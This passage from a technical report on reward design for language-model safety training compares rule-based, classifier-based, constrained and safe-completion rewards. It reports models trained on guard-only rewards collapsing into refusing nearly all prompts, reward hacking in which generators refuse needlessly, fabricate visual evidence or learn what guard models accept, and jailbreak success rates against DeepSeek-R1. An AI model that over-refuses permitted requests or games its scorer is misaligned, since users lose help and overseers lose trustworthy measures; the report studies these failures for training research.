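The researchers compared three versions of a large dialogue model. One was trained only for helpfulness, another also learned from human safety labels, and the third used Rule Based Rewards. Team members judged the replies without knowing which version wrote them. In this test, F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it, so it is high only if a model both avoids unsafe content and answers harmless requests. The last column gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection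 of real conversations.

| Training | Avoids unsafe content | Doesn't refuse harmless requests | F1 | Safe replies on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

Rule Based Rewards beat human labels on F1 because the resulting model refused far fewer harmless requests. F1 is less useful for judging the safety gain, because the model with no safety labels also beat the one with human labels and scored within the margin of error of the Rule Based Rewards model. The safety gain is clearer on WildChat, where Rule Based Rewards cut the share of unsafe replies from 14.3% to 4.8%, but human labels cut it to 1.2%. A developer who considers an unsafe reply much worse than an unnecessary refusal could reasonably prefer the human-label version.

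The over-refusal gap also depends on the test. On 198 harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words such as "kill", the rule-based model answered 99.5% and the human-label model 95.5%.

Part of the gap may come from this particular human data rather than from using human labelers in general. The first model trained on it refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the data for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad example, because the instructions hadn't told annotators how often to include one. The reward model's data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This imbalance was enough to cause the refusals, even though safety examples made up only 1% of the data. The researchers added refusals as bad examples and trained again, which produced the human-label model in the table. Better instructions from the start might have improved it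 further.

Rule Based Rewards make this kind of mistake easier to correct, because a developer can edit a proposition or refit the weights without collecting new labels. The method also uses the rules directly to train the generator, rather than relying on a set of comparisons that may not represent them well. Mu and colleagues also trained a medium-sized model with only 518 human-labelled replies, the number the rule-based method needed, and it did worse than the rule-based model on both safety and over-refusal.

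The weights determine how the generator trades safety against helpfulness. The researchers also tried setting them by hand for the medium-sized model and then multiplying them by ten. With those weights, the model avoided unsafe content 98.6% of the time and answered 87.7% of harmless requests, compared with 94.5% and 93.7% with fitted weights. The published table's two column headings appear to be swapped, so these figures follow the accompanying text. Fitting the weights found a good balance, but a developer with different priorities could choose a different one.

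The grader has to be capable. The largest one judged propositions with 93.6% accuracy, and the next largest with 74.8%. Smaller graders produced models that were about as safe but refused more harmless requests. Mu and colleagues caution that the method suits behaviour that clear rules can describe and would be harder to use for something like the quality of an essay.

### DeepSeek-R1's safety reward model

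DeepSeek used a more conventional scorer. Guo and colleagues collected 106,000 prompts with model-written replies, labelled each reply safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and trained a safety reward model on individual replies. They trained a separate helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of replies. The safety model scores the whole output, including the reasoning before the answer, while the helpfulness model scores only the final answer.

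DeepSeek puts each general prompt in either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and its replies get only the matching reward. Sparrow and Rule Based Rewards add the two scores together instead. DeepSeek's arrangement is simpler, because nobody has to decide how much helpfulness should offset a safety violation. But replies to safety prompts get no helpfulness score to favour a useful safe answer over a bare refusal, and replies to helpfulness prompts get no safety score.

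The total reward also includes a score for correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and another for keeping to one language. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the team used the safety and helpfulness models only in the last 400. They had found that longer training with the helpfulness model led to reward hacking.

### Safety tests of DeepSeek-R1

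For their own tests, Guo and colleagues wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on topics including discrimination, crime and self-harm. They combined these with 2,232 jailbreak templates, which are instructions designed to get past a model's safety training, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. DeepSeek's online service also has a filter that uses a keyword list to flag risky conversations and another model to review them, so the researchers tested R1 with and without it.

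| Model | Unsafe, direct questions | Refused, direct questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe replies to most jailbreaks, despite its safety reward. The filter reduced the share of unsafe replies to 4.3%, mainly by refusing nearly everything. The OpenAI results may include OpenAI's own filters, so they are not directly comparable with those for R1 alone. The second row applies to anyone who downloads R1 and runs it without a filter.

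HELM, an independent evaluation platform at Stanford, tested R1 on four public safety benchmarks. In April 2025, R1 scored 97.5% on direct requests for serious harm and 96.2% on attacks written by people, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 100% and 99.7%. R1 scored higher than Claude on a test of social bias, 96.6% to 92.1%. These results are much more favourable than those from DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, probably because most models have learned to handle plain requests.

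In DeepSeek's own tests on HarmBench, another public benchmark, R1 scored 35.0% without the filter and 89.3% with it. Guo and colleagues blame the failures on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Copyright is only one of the areas HarmBench covers, so it probably doesn't account for all the failures.

These tests measure the combined effect of pretraining, fine-tuning, reasoning training and sometimes a filter, so they can't show what the safety reward achieved. R1 was less safe than DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same pretrained model, but this doesn't mean the reward made R1 less safe, since the two models' later training differed in many other ways. To isolate the reward's effect, DeepSeek would have to repeat the last 400 training steps without it and compare the resulting model with R1, with the filter off for both.

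### Predicting which behaviours will grow

A developer would like to know before training which habits a reward will strengthen. The Reflection Team found that two measurements on the fine-tuned model go a long way: how often a behaviour occurs, and how much better replies with it score than replies without it. They adapted an equation from population genetics, where a gene's spread depends on its frequency and the advantage it gives:

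dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

In this equation, π is the share of replies that show the behaviour, and L is its log-odds, log(π / (1 − π)). The advantage g is the difference in average reward between replies with and without the behaviour, measured in standard deviations within a group. The constant κη reflects how fast the training method learns. A behaviour becomes more common if g is positive, becomes less common if g is negative, and stays at its starting frequency if g is near zero.

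The factor π(1 − π) makes rare behaviours slow to change, because few groups contain them. If g stays constant and a behaviour takes 100 steps to grow from 10% of replies to 50%, the equation implies that growing from 1% to 50% would take about 810. Likewise, if reducing an unwanted behaviour from 50% to 10% takes 100 steps, reducing it from 10% to 1% would take about another 710. The slowdown is milder if the behaviour alone decides the reward, because the standard deviation then shrinks as the behaviour becomes rare, which increases g. Growth from 1% to 50% would then take about 370 steps instead of 810.

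The team estimated κη from one training run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best reward the model could already reach in several attempts. The equation also predicted whether unwanted behaviors would grow or shrink under different rewards, and the team used it to reduce unnecessary formatting and template-like answers.

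These habits are common and easy to detect. A dangerous reply that appears once in 10,000 samples would probably not show up in the few dozen groups of replies the team used to measure π and g. The method is therefore more useful for predicting over-refusal or a preachy tone than rare, severe failures.

### Beam's safety reward

Beam's safety reward comes from a judge that checks whether the reply suits the request. A reply passes if it answers a harmless request, or if it refuses a harmful one or steers the conversation elsewhere. The judge's input includes information that the generator lacks. For a jailbreak, it includes the underlying harmful request, which makes the judge more accurate when the attacker has encoded that request or hidden it among innocent questions. For tasks in which Beam uses software tools, it includes which action would be unsafe.

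Safety tasks made up 5% of the training mix, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Reinforcement learning made the model refuse or redirect harmful requests 8.3% more often in relative terms, but answer harmless ones 10.5% less often. The large share of harmful tasks may have contributed to this drop, since Mu and colleagues found that the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts shifts the balance between safety and over-refusal.

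Reflection then trained a final model to imitate both this model and another trained for coding and similar tasks. That step reversed much of the earlier change. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4%, and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. Compounded over both steps, refusals of harmful requests rose by about 3.5% and answers to harmless ones fell by about 1.6%. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

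## Keeping the model from refusing everything

A generator that refuses every request never writes an unsafe reply, so a scorer that checks only for safety gives it the highest score. Beam's loss of harmless answers was moderate, but other rewards have produced models that refuse nearly everything in a safety test. Developers have tried several ways to prevent this.

### Why refusal wins

A safety-only reward gives a refusal and a careful answer the same score when both pass, but training favors refusals because they pass more reliably. Suppose a generator writes eight replies to the staircase question. Four are one-line refusals, and four are attempts to discuss the plot without the method. The guard model passes all the refusals and three of the attempts, but flags the fourth for giving away a detail. GRPO then gives each passing reply an advantage of +0.38 and the flagged one −2.65. The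 refusals average +0.38 and the attempts average −0.38, so the training step makes careful answers as a group less likely, even though most of them were safe.

A stock refusal also has the advantage of suiting many requests. If the training set contains only harmful prompts, it has no cases where refusing is a mistake.

### Two rewards for Qwen3-4B

An experiment in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how far this can go. The Qwen team trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on the guard model's verdict alone and another on the reward for safety and helpfulness described in the opening section. The guard-only reward is

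1 if the guard model labels both the reasoning and the final reply "safe"
0 otherwise

A "controversial" label therefore earns nothing. The hybrid reward is

min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the reply is unsafe
min(−5, h) if the reply is a refusal
h otherwise

Here h is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2, and min takes the lower of the two numbers. The table shows both rewards for three replies to the staircase question, calculated with invented helpfulness scores.

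| Reply | Guard model's label | h | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot outline with the rigged staircase | Unsafe | 4 | 0 | −10 |
| "I can't help with that." | Safe, refusal | −2 | 1 | −5 |
| Motive, misdirection and aftermath, no method | Safe | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The refusal and the careful answer get the same score under the guard-only reward. Under the hybrid reward, their scores differ by eight points, which is more than the five-point difference between the refusal and the unsafe outline.

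The team built the training data only from harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak training set, including both plain requests and jailbreaks. They had Qwen3-4B write eight replies to each prompt and dropped every prompt whose replies were all safe or all unsafe. This left 6,700 examples for training the model to answer directly and 13,700 for training it to reason first.

The table gives the results for direct answers. WildGuard judged safety and counted refusals. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, also judged safety. Arena-Hard tests the quality of answers to general requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

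| Model | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The guard-only model refused 96.6% of the 2,210 test prompts, or about 2,135. Many of these refusals were reasonable, because 2,000 of the prompts were harmful. But even if the model refused every harmful prompt, it must also have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones.

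The model still answered ordinary questions, since its Arena-Hard score fell by only one point and its mathematics and coding scores barely changed. The refusals seem to have spread mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. A developer who checked only general benchmarks could miss the problem.

### A disagreement between judges

The hybrid model refused only about 117 prompts, so it gave some other kind of reply to at least 1,883 of the 2,000 harmful ones. WildGuard labeled 1.9% of all the hybrid model's replies unsafe, while Qwen3-235B labeled 13.5% unsafe.

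Qwen3-235B was stricter than WildGuard with every model. The gap between the two judges narrowed from 17.2 points before training to 11.6 points after it, so the gap alone is not a sign of gaming. But of the replies that Qwen3-235B rejected as harmful, WildGuard passed at least a third before training and at least 86% after training with the hybrid reward.

Training evidently removed most of the replies that both judges reject but left many that only one rejects. The generator may have learned what guard models tend to accept, and WildGuard, itself a guard model, may miss the same problems as the scorer. Alternatively, Qwen3-235B may be too strict about fiction and general information. Without human labels for the disputed replies, 86.5% is the more cautious estimate.

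The size of the penalties may also have encouraged risky answers. Suppose an acceptable answer has a helpfulness score of 3 and the guard model flags such attempts with probability p. The expected reward for attempting an answer is

3(1 − p) − 10p = 3 − 13p

The expected reward for attempting an answer is higher than the −5 for a refusal whenever p, the probability that the guard model flags the answer, is below 8/13, or about 62%. The generator therefore gains by answering even when the guard model is more likely than not to flag the answer. Changing the penalty for unsafe replies from −10 to −50 would lower the break-even point to about 15%.

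The refusal penalty also depends on how well the guard model recognises refusals. On WildGuardTest, a public set of labelled conversations, about one in six replies that the model classified as refusals were not refusals. If some of these were partial answers, the hybrid reward would have discouraged the kind of reply it was meant to promote.

At least one other skill declined even when the reward included helpfulness. When the model reasoned before answering, its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9 to 51.2 with the hybrid reward and to 53.1 with the guard-only reward.

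### Penalising refusals only where they are wrong

The hybrid reward penalises every refusal, including refusals of requests that deserve one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, avoid this by labelling each training prompt harmful or harmless. A refusal earns a reward if the prompt is harmful and costs the same amount if it is harmless. For harmless prompts, each answer can also earn a bonus:

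bonus = max(0, (h − group average) / group standard deviation)

An answer that is more helpful than average gets a bonus, and the rest get zero. The cut-off at zero keeps a mediocre answer from scoring as badly as a refusal.

The method needs fewer than 200 training steps. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in WildGuardTest from 31.6% to 6.4%. The model also answered more of the harmless questions that look suspicious, 91.3% instead of 88.9%. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the jailbreak success rate fell from 27.1% to 0.3%, but the model answered fewer of the harmless questions, 93.1% instead of 96.3%. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct lost 8.3 points on a school mathematics test.

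The main weakness is that the prompt's label alone determines whether refusing or answering is rewarded. A program detects refusals by looking for set phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply", and no guard model evaluates the reply during training. A discussion of the plot without the method therefore earns nothing for safety if the staircase question is labelled harmful, while the outline with the rigged staircase can earn the full bonus if the question is labelled harmless.

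*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) combines prompt labels with a guard model. A safe reply to a harmful prompt gets a reward of 1.5. For a sensitive but harmless prompt, a safe reply gets 0.5 and answering the question adds 1.0, so a refusal gets a third of the possible reward. The generator can also call a tool that looks up written safety rules. Within a group, the training algorithm gives extra weight to the rarer choice between using the tool and answering directly.

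Giving Qwen3-4B the tool without any training raised its average safety score from 65.7% to 92.8%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 23.4%. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised the safety score to 96.0% and cut these refusals to 16.3%, and reinforcement learning then brought the figures to 98.9% and 6.0%. Refusals fell more during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewarded the model for answering harmless questions. Qwen3Guard supplied both the rewards and the test verdicts, so part of the improvement may be better agreement with that classifier.

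### Mixing in harmless prompts

Adding harmless examples to the training data, which seems the simplest way to reduce over-refusal, can make a model less safe. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on STAR-1, a public set of safety examples with written reasoning, both with and without its harmless examples. The table shows averages over five safety tests and five over-refusal tests.

| Model | Safe, harmful examples only | Safe, with harmless examples | Harmless prompts refused, harmful examples only | Harmless prompts refused, with harmless examples |
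|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.2% | 83.1% | 22.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 84.7% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.6% | 88.5% | 18.8% | 15.0% |

Each model's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell by just under four percentage points, and its safety score fell by between four and seven points. Much of the safety loss came from jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, the 4B model's safety fell from 76.2% to 56.3%. A jailbreak usually looks like an innocent request, so examples that teach a model to answer innocent requests can also teach it to answer jailbreaks.

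In reinforcement learning, harmless prompts help only if the reward distinguishes an answer from a refusal. If the reward comes only from a guard classifier, a cake recipe and a refusal to provide one both score 1. The model then has no difference in reward to learn from, so the prompt does nothing to discourage refusals. At most, it dilutes the training signal from harmful prompts, where refusing has an advantage.

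### Setting a limit on harm

The rewards so far fix in advance how much helpfulness a safety violation costs. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, instead set a limit on harm and adjusted the price during training. They had people compare replies separately for helpfulness and for harm, and trained a model on each set of comparisons. The reward model gives a helpfulness score R. The cost model gives a harm score C, which is positive for harmful replies and negative for harmless ones. The goal is to

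maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

where d is a safety margin that the developer chooses. To solve this, the method uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as the current price of harm. The generator trains on R − λC. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and if the average cost is below it, λ falls.

The invented scores below show why the price matters.

| Reply | R | C | R − λC at λ = 0.2 | At λ = 1 | At λ = 3 |
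|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | 1 | −5 |
| Careful answer | 2 | −1 | 2.2 | 3 | 5 |
| Flat refusal | −1 | −3 | −0.4 | 2 | 8 |

The careful answer scores highest overall only when the cost model's score has a moderate weight. The harmful instructions score highest if the weight is too low, and the refusal does if it is too high, because the cost model scores the refusal as even safer than the careful answer. The right weight also changes as the generator improves, so one that suits the start of training may cause refusals later.

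Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model with little safety training, and ran the procedure three times with new labels each time. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful replies and added them to the data. On the test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.1% of Alpaca's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. People also considered the final model much more helpful, so it can't have reached 2.45% by refusing everything.

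For comparison, the researchers trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more improved safety but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight, according to GPT-4. Training with a plain safety classifier's output as the cost also produced a much less safe model than training with the cost model, which had learned from both comparisons and safe/unsafe labels. This result is relevant to anyone planning to use a ready-made guard model, although it comes from one small generator.

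Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The method required a large amount of human work, and Dai and colleagues call the expense substantial. They tested only single exchanges, so the results don't show how well the method works in longer conversations.

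The limit applies to the average cost, so very safe replies can offset harmful ones. For example, nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. The researchers had wanted every reply's cost to stay below zero but found that too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning.

Later methods change the cost limit or how training enforces it. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average cost. SafeDPO keeps a similar goal but replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training.

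### Judging the answer instead of the decision to refuse

A refusal penalty still leaves the model choosing mainly between refusing and complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from that choice when it trained GPT-5. One example in the paper is a request for the exact electrical specifications needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the user asked for the same information in blunter words. Its training had focused on the apparent intention behind the request, which a user can disguise, even though the danger lay in the answer.

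In safe-completion training, the generator first imitates examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s

where s is a safety score and h a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation of OpenAI's policy gets s = 0, a minor one gets something in between, and a reply that follows the policy gets s = 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by helping in another way, such as explaining the risk and pointing to a safe alternative. The reward model for CSRM's generators also multiplied safety by helpfulness, but OpenAI's definition of helpfulness gives credit to a good refusal.

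With invented scores, four replies to the pyrotechnics question might compare as follows:

| Reply | s | h | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons, safety standards and a checklist for the supplier | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with one minor detail that breaks the policy | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

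The flat refusal is now a poor choice, which removes the main cause of over-refusal. With a graded score, however, a small violation can raise the overall reward if it makes the reply useful enough, as the last row shows.

OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illegal activity so that it depended on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than on whether the user was asking for instructions. Under the new policy, the model may describe common methods of car theft in general terms but may not explain how to carry one out. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

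### How well safe-completion training works

To isolate the effect of the new training, Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in whether the safety training rewarded refusals or safe completions. They tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each prompt, and used another model to judge the replies.

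The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on plainly harmless or malicious ones. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of its safe replies rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that increase comes from the scale, which scores a flat refusal as 1 and a reply with concrete alternatives as 3, so a model that refuses just as often but adds useful suggestions will score much higher.

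The new version did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably minor, because unsafe replies to malicious prompts were less often highly harmful than with refusal training. One would expect this from a reward that lets helpfulness make up for small violations. Whether it is a good trade depends on how much harm a determined user could do by combining several minor violations, which a test of single replies doesn't measure.

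Human reviewers largely confirmed the results. They compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer replies that reviewers called clearly unsafe.

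On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, some of them harmless, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. GPT-5 did much better than o3 on the same prompts. Of GPT-5's unsafe replies, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This comparison is less informative about the reward because the models also differ in design, training data and general ability.

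*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to preserve a model's decision to refuse while steering the rest of the reply towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This suits products whose owners want a clear refusal. Mu and colleagues' Rule Based Rewards similarly sought to improve refusals, but did so in training, by specifying what a good refusal should contain.

### Avoiding the filter's threshold

OpenAI's scorers judge the model's reply alone, but many products also have a filter that blocks unsafe replies before the user sees them. Ball and Haupt argue that a generator trained for such a product should take the filter into account. Let t be the probability that a reply is unsafe, according to a guard model, and suppose the filter blocks the reply if t is at or above a threshold τ. The expected value of a reply is

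u − t if t < τ (the user sees it)
−λ(1 − t) if t ≥ τ (the filter blocks it)

Here u is the reply's value to the user. The penalty is 1 for showing an unsafe reply and λ for blocking a safe one. This λ is unrelated to the weight on harm in Safe RLHF. With u = 1, λ = 1 and τ = 0.5, a reply with t = 0.05 is worth 0.95, and one with t = 0.45 is worth 0.55. Above the threshold, at t = 0.55, the value drops to −0.45, because the filter blocks a reply that has a 45% chance of being harmless. At t = 0.95 it rises to −0.05, because the blocked reply has only a 5% chance of being harmless.

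Replies near the threshold therefore cause most of the errors in both directions. Training that only tries to get replies past the filter can leave many of them just below it. Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, pushes replies away from the threshold on both sides with the reward

u + t if t ≥ 0.5
u − t if t < 0.5

In this formula, u comes from a helpfulness reward model, and t comes from Llama Guard 2.

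They trained four models with GRPO and a KL penalty on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. They cut off each reply at 96 tokens during training. They compared each trained model with the original on held-out prompts, with the filter on for both. GPT-4.1 rated helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harm from 0 to 3. They also ran the guard-only version, which drops the helpfulness score and gives a reward of −(1 − t) above the threshold and −t below it.

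| Model | Helpfulness: original | Full reward | Guard-only | Harm: original | Full reward | Guard-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The full reward made all four models less harmful. Helpfulness rose clearly only for the 0.5B and Gemma models, and the 14B model's small loss could be due to chance. The 0.5B model became less helpful under the guard-only reward because it collapsed into refusals, as described above. The paper's text at one point attributes this collapse to the 7B model, but its table shows that it was the 0.5B model. The other three models did about as well without the helpfulness score as with it.

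This looks inconsistent with the result for Qwen3-4B, which learned to refuse nearly all the test prompts under a guard-only reward. The training prompts may explain the difference. The Qwen team used only harmful prompts, while more than a third of Ball and Haupt's were ordinary instructions, for which an answer is as certain to pass as a refusal. The KL penalty and the short replies may also have limited how much the models changed. Neither team tested these explanations.

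### Rewarding replies that the filter should block

The obvious objection to Boundary Guidance is that it rewards plainly unsafe replies on the assumption that a filter will stop them. The published formula rewards these replies more than the argument for the method justifies. In the argument, a certainly safe reply is worth u and a certainly unsafe one, which the filter blocks, is worth 0, but the formula gives them u and u + 1. Ball and Haupt say the two versions match up to constants, but the constant differs on each side of the threshold, so it changes which reply scores higher. Harm still fell in their experiments, perhaps because differences in the helpfulness score outweighed the extra point.

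Another of their experiments rewarded unsafe replies more directly. If the guard model classified a prompt as unsafe, the reward increased with the probability that the reply was unsafe, to make the reply easier to catch. Harm rose in three of the four models, from 0.14 to 0.27 for Qwen2.5-14B, and helpfulness fell by 0.22 to 0.25 points in all four. The filter blocked 305 of the 14B model's replies, up from 33, but it missed others, including advice on joining illegal online communities anonymously and tips for cheating in an exam.

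Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the method depends on the filter being accurate when it is confident. There is reason to doubt that it will be, because most guard models were overconfident in the calibration results covered in the section on building the scorer. The tests also didn't measure how the trained generator behaves without its filter. Anyone who releases the weights, or who might later switch to a more permissive filter, should use a reward that always scores safe replies higher than unsafe ones.

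### When the model cannot tell what is risky

Even rewards that penalise over-refusal can cause it if the generator is unsure whether a request is harmful. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images, to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The models came in four sizes, from 2 billion to 32 billion weights. Most of the rewards were hand-written rules rather than learned classifiers, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned classifiers.

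The simplest reward gave +3 for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it. For a harmless request, it gave +1.5 for an answer and −1.5 for a refusal. If the generator can only estimate the probability q that a request is risky, its expected reward is 4.5q − 1.5 for refusing and 1.5 − 4.5q for answering, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever q is above one third. For requests that the researchers had labelled ambiguous, the reward was +2 for refusing and +0.5 for answering.

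A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether the replies exploited the reward, for example by refusing needlessly or giving a generic answer. With the simplest reward, it flagged 42.6% of the 2B model's replies on clear-cut requests and 48.1% when the data included ambiguous ones. The rate was even higher among replies that the reward scored above those of the model before reinforcement learning, which suggests that training created many of the failures. The 32B model exploited the reward in only 18.3% of its replies, but its answers were worse than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

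A second reward also gave credit for words that appeared in a reference answer. This lowered the rate from 42.6% to 25.5% for the 2B model and from 18.3% to 11.9% for the 32B model. A stock refusal shares few words with a good answer to a harmless question, so refusing was no longer an easy way to score well.

Giving credit for evidence from the image was less successful. The researchers listed the objects in each picture, rewarded replies for mentioning them, and penalized words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. The exploitation rate rose at all four model sizes, from 25.5% to 27.7% for the 2B model. A reply could name objects in the picture without using them to answer the question. In one example from a related chart task, the model gave the right answer but made up the visual evidence. When a model with access to the image checked the evidence on the chart task, the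 exploitation rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

Yao and colleagues also tested an extreme reward that gave +5 to one exact refusal sentence, +1 to other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 to everything else, with a further deduction for long replies. Many replies collapsed into short templates. The judge found exploitation in 48% to 53% of replies with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each reply with the average of the others in its group. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the effect of a single very large reward. GRPO slowed the collapse but could not prevent it, because the refusal sentence still earned a higher reward than any useful answer.

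## Training the generator against a discriminator or an attacker

Most of the methods so far use a fixed set of prompts and a fixed scorer. Adversarial training replaces one of these with a model trained against the generator. A discriminator replaces the scorer and learns to distinguish the generator's replies from good ones, while the generator learns to write replies that the discriminator classifies as good. An attacker replaces the prompt set and learns to write prompts that make the generator fail, as judged by a fixed scorer. LaMDA's discriminator was trained on crowdworkers' labels and never against the generator, so it is not adversarial in either sense.

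### Learning to pass as human

Early neural dialogue models often replied "I don't know", because a bland reply fits almost any remark. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, tried to fix this with a version of the Turing test. Their discriminator estimates the probability that a person wrote the last reply in a conversation, and the generator receives that probability as its reward.

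Both models first go through ordinary training. Training then alternates between them. The discriminator trains for five steps, with replies from film subtitles as human examples and the generator's replies as machine examples. The generator then trains for one step on the discriminator's scores.

As in GRPO, a single reward for the whole reply would make all its words more likely or all of them less likely, so the researchers gave each word its own reward. They had the generator finish each partial reply five times and averaged the discriminator's scores for the results. A 20-word reply needs 100 completions, so they also tried training the discriminator on partial replies, which was much faster but made the discriminator less accurate.

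Training on the discriminator's rewards alone failed within hours. Whenever the generator got slightly worse, the discriminator classified nearly all its replies as machine-generated, and their rewards fell together. The generator then received low rewards for bad replies but no example of a good one. The remedy was to alternate the reward-based updates with ordinary training on the human replies.

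Human judges preferred the resulting model's replies to those of an earlier system 62% of the time, and preferred the earlier system's 18% of the time. For three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. But a separately trained classifier still identified over 90% of the new model's replies as machine-written. The classifier misclassified 37% of replies from an ordinary model that chose its words more randomly as human-written, although that model's replies were sometimes incoherent or ungrammatical.

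Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018), in *Dialogue Generation*, got less encouraging results when they tested the same method on film scripts. Crowdworkers rated replies from 0 (unusable) to 2 (natural and informative). The adversarial model averaged 0.39, and the same generator with ordinary training averaged 0.40. The researchers point out that a discriminator's rewards can be sparse and unstable, and that the generator may end up giving the same reply, even an ungrammatical one, in every conversation.

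Their first remedy adds a bonus for entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the generator gave each word it chose. Entropy is 0 if the generator always picks the same next word, and log 10, or about 2.3, if it chooses evenly among ten words. The bonus raised the average rating to 0.53. Replacing the discriminator with a reward model that scores each word in context raised it only to 0.54, though judges who compared the two versions directly preferred the reward model's version by 36% to 27%. The raters often disagreed, and they considered 59% of the best model's replies unusable.

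### Why "looks human" is not "is safe"

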